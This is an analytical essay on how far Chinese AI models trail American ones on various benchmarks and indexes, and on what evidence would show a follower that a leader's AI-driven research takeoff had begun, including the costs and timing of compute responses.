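| Test | Type | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 74% |
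| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held out | 78% | 44% |

A developer that trains its models to do well on public tests would get results like these. But the public tests are also easier. When the best model scores 96%, a model that makes more than twice as many mistakes can still be only a few points behind. On a set of hacking challenges that CAISI took from a public platform, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Difficult tests can therefore produce a large gap even when the questions aren't secret.

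The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a chart from the agency CAISI as showing a widening gap, and contrasts it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis on which the gap had stayed fairly steady. The article also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI claims only that the American lead tends to be about eight months.

The ECI supports CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro is about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored almost 2 points higher, which puts it only five to six and a half months behind. CAISI's estimate is for V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Eight months is therefore a sound estimate for DeepSeek but probably too long for China as a whole.

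### What users prefer

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure compares ratings based on people's choices between two models' answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, about 40 points above the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0.

A percentage is a poor way to express this difference because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing how often people preferred either model. On the usual scale, a 40-point lead means people choose the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

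That gap is small enough that users would notice little difference. But in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%, or about 6 points. The gap had therefore grown, though it was still small, and two readings are too few to establish a trend.

Preference ratings understate differences between models on hard problems, because most users ask for things that several models do well, and few can tell which of two long proofs is correct. The ratings are better evidence about the market for everyday assistants than about which country's models would be more useful in AI research.

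### Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, several observers concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China lagged by six to 12 months. Analysts cited in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

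K3's results depended heavily on the task:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, judged by users | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work with many files (private test) | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Attack on a simulated company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

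The web-page and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The two hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the hacking results measure the models' capabilities rather than what they will do for an ordinary customer.

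The same model can therefore have very different lags on different indexes. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was good at both. The ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is, so failing at expert mathematics lowers a model's score more there.

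Moonshot's choice of tests also favoured K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests in the full set.

Private tests can show a wider gap than public ones, but they don't always. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. But AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in the table, is completely private, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second on it, behind Fable 5. The size of the gap seems to depend at least as much on what a test measures as on whether its questions are secret.

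Private tests can exaggerate the gap. Researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the LessWrong post warns that a hosted copy may perform worse than the original. That probably doesn't explain CAISI's result for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model itself and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

In cybersecurity, open models were catching up before K3 appeared. AISI found that they had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025, but that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were only 4 to 7 months behind (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the lag had grown again.

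### Release dates and unreleased models

How far behind a follower looks depends on whether it or the leader released a model most recently. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The article's headline nonetheless described China as closing the gap.

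The most optimistic figures appeared in early October. The state newspaper China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. This followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (Cheng, 2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the lag at two to three months. Both figures describe a favourable moment for China, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November.

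These measurements leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI says this is one reason its estimates may be too low, but the effect on the lag can be small. K3's ECI score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, so counting it from then would add only nine days to the lower estimate of K3's lag.

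Comparing only released models can understate the capability gap. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back. Both companies had released those models by late October. If scaling01 was right, Moonshot narrowed its gap with the best public models in July more than its gap with the best models the leaders had built.

### The evidence from late 2026

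In early December, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with a score of 47. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62.

Much of that drop came from a change in the tests. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more private questions to its index. Qi notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. He considers the new version fairer because it measures the long and difficult work that now matters most. If he is right, the old index failed to show a large gap. But without older models' scores on the new tests, the 18 points between Fable 5.2 and K3.1 Pro don't show that the gap grew in the autumn.

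The ECI gives better, though indirect, evidence of recent widening. *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Fable 5 had held the record in the summer with 162.5, so the frontier rose by more than 11 points in about five months, or roughly 27 points a year. That is almost double the long-run pace, though revisions to earlier scores could change the figure.

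China would have needed a model that scored about 169 in November to match K3's 5-point gap. *The Epoch Brief* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, 3 points below that (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). K3.1 Pro ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index, so it is unlikely that any Chinese model had reached 169. If Chinese models were still five to seven months behind, the gap in November would have been about 11 to 16 points.

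The record fits a roughly constant lag behind a faster leader better than it fits a Chinese slowdown. Chinese models improved by about 12 points on the ECI between August 2025 and August 2026, close to the frontier's long-run pace. The gap widened when American progress sped up in early 2026, but K3 reversed that increase within months. Another American speedup probably widened the gap again in the autumn.

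The next Chinese releases will show whether the lag is growing too. If the lag stays at five to seven months, a Chinese model should match Fable 5's score by about January 2027 and Fable 5.2's between April and June.

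## What evidence would tell a follower that its bet has failed, and would it come in time?

A follower could probably tell that its bet had failed without inside information from the leading companies, but not in time to build more computing capacity. It would need several bad readings to rule out chance, and by then a one-year takeoff would be half over. It therefore has to use early, unreliable signs to make the decisions that take longest to carry out.

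### Five tests

| Measurement | Sign of failure | Sign that the bet is still sound | Innocent explanation for a bad reading | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap after each of the follower's main releases | About 11 ECI points or more, twice in a row | About 7 points or less | The leader happened to release a strong model just before | Yes, for released models |
| Imitation time divided by the leader's doubling time | Keeps rising | Steady or falling | The leader got a one-time boost | Roughly |
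| Leader's research speed-up compared with the follower's | The leader doubles its pace and the follower speeds up less than 1.4 times | Similar speed-ups | AI produces more code but little extra progress | The follower can measure only its own |
| Delay before the leader sells its best model | Every leading company keeps a much better research model to itself for two generations | The best models go on sale within weeks | Safety, government limits or high running costs | Partly, often months later |
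| Compute ratio after the follower doubles its investment | No lower after two years | Falling as planned | Construction delays | Mostly |

**Capability gap.** The gap between the best American and Chinese models averaged about 6 points on the seven dates compared earlier, with a standard deviation of almost 3, so a gap of 11 points is unusual. But a follower that gave up when the gap reached 11 points in May 2026 would have acted on a false alarm, because Kimi K3 soon more than halved the gap. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency, the gap fell from 2.4 doublings to 1.1.

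**Imitation time** has already grown when measured in doublings of AI time horizons. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag equalled one doubling. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag equals 1.7 doublings. The comparison is rough because the lag and the doubling time come from different indexes. A follower could measure imitation time more accurately by timing individual advances, such as the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

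A follower can estimate how much AI has sped up the leader's research by measuring the speed-up in its own. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, is about as capable as the American models of five months earlier. If Moonshot measured how much K3 speeds up its researchers' work, it would learn roughly how much models of that level had helped the American labs. The estimate would always be out of date by the length of the lag, and it could be wrong because two models with the same score may not be equally useful for research.

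Moonshot would have to measure finished research, because easier measures can mislead. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved little human interaction, according to Wang Lingyi's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* ("Recursive self-improvement: how far has AI come?"), on the Chinese site Huxiu.

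When Anthropic published its August risk report, it had an unreleased model called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. A follower that watched only general scores would have missed most of this lead.

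Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may not have released Model 2 because it built the model for internal tasks, considered it too dangerous, or worried that it would speed up competitors. Only the last reason would mean that Anthropic was deliberately holding followers back. But the delay matters in every case, because the follower can't use the model.

**Compute.** In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute doubled its investment, and the leader's advantage fell from 10 to 7.7 after two years. A ratio still at 10 would mean that the leader had raised its own investment to match. Orders and factory plans would show this earlier. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, Nvidia's advantage over it in new computing power will almost quadruple between 2026 and 2028. In that case, China would fail this test.

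### A large gap or a growing one

Sytsma recommends watching for changes of regime as well as capability milestones, such as the first model to pass a certain test. A change of regime comes when the leader's advantage starts helping it pull further ahead, which could happen while the gap is still small.

A follower needs at least three readings to see such a change. Suppose it measures the gap, in doublings, at four successive releases:

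| Release | Gap that is settling | Gap that feeds itself |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Fourth | 1.9 | 3.4 |

In the middle column, each increase is half the size of the last, and the gap never exceeds 2. In the right-hand column, each increase is one and a half times the last, and the gap grows without limit. The columns are identical until the third release, when they differ by half a doubling, or about 2 ECI points, which is less than the usual variation in the gap. At the fourth release they differ by almost 7 points, which would be hard to miss. Leading Chinese developers have recently released major models about every three months, so at that pace the follower would get a hint after six months and fairly good evidence after nine.

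Sytsma also recommends tracking the strength of the feedback directly by measuring how fast the leader deploys AI, how heavily it reinvests in hardware and how much it learns from use. Revenue is a public clue to the first two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

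That may only reflect a changing mix of companies, rather than a cycle gaining strength. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, overall growth would have risen even if neither company had sped up. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the revenue.

The most direct test is whether an improved AI system is better at making the next improvement. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning to improve itself, step by step?") describes AIDE², an agent system that ran unattended for eight days and made seven successive improvements to itself. It also did better on tasks it had not seen. But nobody has shown that the later versions were better at improving themselves than the first. Wang's additional test is whether each round of improvement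 makes the next one cheaper.

For a whole company, the equivalent test is how much each additional ECI point adds to research effort. A rise from Anthropic's rough figure of 7–9% towards Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% would be much more worrying than another record score, but it is harder to see from outside.

### What the leader could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Most come from a company's internal records. These five would be especially useful to a follower:

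| Metric | Sign of more automation | Other explanations | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company uses its compute | More goes to AI agents working inside the company, relative to serving customers | Changes in demand, or more efficient models | Rough estimates from spending |
| Number of researchers | The company needs fewer people for the same research | Funding, the job market or a new strategy | Rough counts from sites such as LinkedIn |
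| Compute's share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs or dearer chips | Little, unless the company reports it |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding and more directing and checking of AI | New priorities | Almost nothing |
| What AI may do without approval | AI can start large training runs by itself | The written rules may differ from practice | Almost nothing |

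Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations start by tracking compute use and headcount. But headcount could easily mislead a follower. Until AI can do the whole job, people may become more valuable, because the work they still do limits how fast everything else can proceed. A leader might therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it no longer needed them.

Every measure of how much research a company has automated has the same problem. AI might do almost all of the work, but progress might barely speed up while people still choose the research directions. If AI then learned to choose them too, progress could accelerate dramatically while the measured share of automated work rose only slightly.

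Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators that record automation only after it has happened. Tests of how well AI performs research tasks give earlier warning, but they don't show how soon a company can use those skills in real work.

Public research is a limited substitute for company records. METR's notes describe an attempt to find out whether AI has sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, using public records of their dates. Another note classifies human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A follower could track whether such improvements were arriving faster and whether AI's share of them was growing. But these records show what AI can do for everyone, and they would not include a leader's secret improvements.

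### Reasons to hide and reasons to exaggerate

A leader has good reason to hide the best evidence, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment show. Chan and colleagues say companies might also understate automation because they fear government intervention. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the kinds of internal evidence behind Anthropic's February report, including research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

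A follower that stole this evidence could be better informed than it is now, but it probably still wouldn't have a clear answer. METR saw much of what Anthropic later redacted and found that it often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

Companies may also exaggerate their progress toward self-improvement. Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (2026), a survey of Chinese work on self-improving AI, reports that a start-up can add at least 20% to its valuation by putting "self-training" in its pitch. In June, Anthropic said it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement and called for "the option" to pause AI development worldwide. Critics have called such warnings marketing hype, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026).

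Even an honestly reported score can be impossible to interpret. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 57.9% on its index of self-improvement skills, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as fixing research systems, running experiments and helping to improve another model. But Huxiu notes that OpenAI did not publish the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula. The rise suggests that the newer model is better at research work, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much faster the company's research became.

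Anthropic's survey figure of a fourfold productivity gain caused similar confusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic either publish its own precise estimate, with reasons, or stop citing surveys it didn't consider meaningful.

A follower can give more weight to statements and actions that would hurt the leader if they were misleading. A company can be sued for false statements in a securities filing, so Anthropic's statement in its November filing that it had met its acceleration threshold is stronger evidence than a blog post. A company also gives up sales when it withholds a model. But neither is proof, since the filing relied partly on expectations and a company may withhold a model for safety reasons.

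### Why confirmation comes too late

Suppose a takeoff begins in month 0 and lasts a year. The follower needs about six months, or two more releases, to confirm that the gap is growing. New computing capacity takes at least another 15 months, slightly less than the 18 months assumed earlier. The extra chips would start running in month 21 at the earliest, nine months after the takeoff ended.

Faster responses could still arrive in time:

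| Response | Decision | Delay | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the chips the country already has | Month 6 | Up to 1 month | Month 7 |
| Make more chips in existing plants, for data centres that are ready to receive them | Month 6 | About 5 months | Month 11 |
| Build new capacity after confirming the trend | Month 6 | 15 months | Month 21 |
| Build new capacity at the first sign of a takeoff | Month 0 | 15 months | Month 15 |
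| Build new capacity before the takeoff | 9 months before | 15 months | Month 6 |

Even if the follower recognises the takeoff on its first day, chips ordered then will arrive too late. To have them by the takeoff's midpoint, the follower must order them nine months before the takeoff begins, when the capability gap does not yet show that one is coming. It therefore has to rely on signs that could appear earlier, such as AI getting better at research tasks, leaders withholding models that are especially good at research, or each new model adding more to the leader's productivity than the last.

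The six months of waiting also put the follower further behind than usual. If the takeoff fits ten years of progress into one year at a steady rate, the leader makes what would once have been five years of progress while the follower confirms the trend.

Sytsma argues that waiting for certainty is a strategic choice, and that the harm from delay grows faster the longer a follower waits. He recommends preparing ways to respond quickly. For example, a follower could build data centres and connect them to power before deciding whether to fill them with chips. That would cost much less than buying the chips too, and it would cut the delay after a decision from 15 months to about five if the chip plants had spare capacity. A follower could also settle in advance who would control a national pool of chips, since a dispute about control could take longer than moving the work.

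A follower therefore needs different standards of evidence for different decisions. It can wait for a confirmed trend before pooling its chips, because pooling takes only weeks and it can return the chips later, but it can't wait that long to start building.

### What a false alarm costs

China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to the lower of the two earlier estimates. Doubling that rate for 15 months would cost up to $50 billion more. If no takeoff came, the companies could still use the chips to serve customers. If they recovered half the extra cost this way, they would lose up to $25 billion.

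Whether to take that risk depends on how much loss early action could prevent. If the follower would lose $1 trillion by failing, and building early would prevent that loss a quarter of the time, it should build once it thinks the chance of a takeoff is above 10%. If failure would cost only $200 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. The losses are made up, and a government that feared losing its independence might refuse to put a price on it. But when the possible loss is large enough, a follower might reasonably act on evidence that would not convince a scientist.

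A false alarm causes other problems. A follower that rushed to build bigger models would take chips away from the applications it hoped to win with. The leader might respond by investing more or tightening export controls. After one or two false alarms, officials might ignore a real warning.

Requiring several tests to agree would prevent many of these mistakes. If each of the five tests independently gave a false warning 20% of the time, at least one would do so 67% of the time, but three or more would do so only about 6% of the time. In practice the errors are related, because one strong American release affects several tests at once. Waiting for three tests to agree also takes time, so this rule suits pooling chips better than starting construction.

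A follower should demand much stronger evidence before taking steps it can't reverse. Building data centres it doesn't need would waste money, but mistakenly attacking the leader's could start a war.

### How China is reading the signs

Chinese developers are paying attention to self-improving AI. At the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, said that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow reports that she told an audience of major policymakers and investors that a practical path to it already existed.

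By the autumn, several companies were putting parts of this into practice, according to Leiphone:

- **Zhipu** had an agent based on its GLM-5.3 model build the software that serves a new model to users, on 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The agent took two weeks and raised throughput to 3.2 times its starting level. In August, founder Tang Jie said the next major model, GLM-6.0, would be "fully self-trained". The company planned to spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on self-improvement.
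- **ModelBest** had AI write a program for training large models. It matched the baseline performance of Nvidia's established software after eight hours and surpassed it within two and a half days. Leiphone estimates that three to five top engineers would have needed at least six months.
- **DeepSeek** built a system that creates about three million isolated test environments a day, in which AI agents can practise and learn.
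- **Moonshot** put an agent in charge of spotting failures during training. It chooses from 26 recovery plans based on past problems.

These projects could help with two of a follower's main weaknesses, its shortage of chips and its slower research. But the results come from narrow engineering tasks with clear measures of success, the kind that AI already does best. Zhipu's 3.2-fold gain is measured against the system's own starting point, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with good engineers. None of the companies has published an estimate of how much faster its research has become overall. Leiphone reports that no Chinese company yet lets AI directly rewrite a model's weights.

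Chinese researchers are also developing ways to judge how close the loop is to closing. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports on "The Last AI Built by Humans", a study by researchers from leading universities and technology companies. Leiphone says the 35-author study places most systems at the world's leading companies between the first and second of five levels. Wang's review, from late November, likewise concludes that partial self-improvement exists but the full loop does not.

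There is much less public evidence that Chinese officials think following is about to stop working. They heard Luo's speech, but the government's AI+ Initiative still concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. Recent successes also give them reason for confidence. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that "fast following" had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. Alibaba, one of the companies whose new models prompted that assessment, owns the newspaper that published the article. The capability gap has probably widened since July.

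The companies seem to be hedging rather than changing strategy. They still learn from American models, but are building their own research systems in case that learning becomes harder. Tang says the hardest part is getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how good its own training results are. If GLM-6.0 can do that, Zhipu will have evidence about its own research speed that it can't get by watching the Americans.
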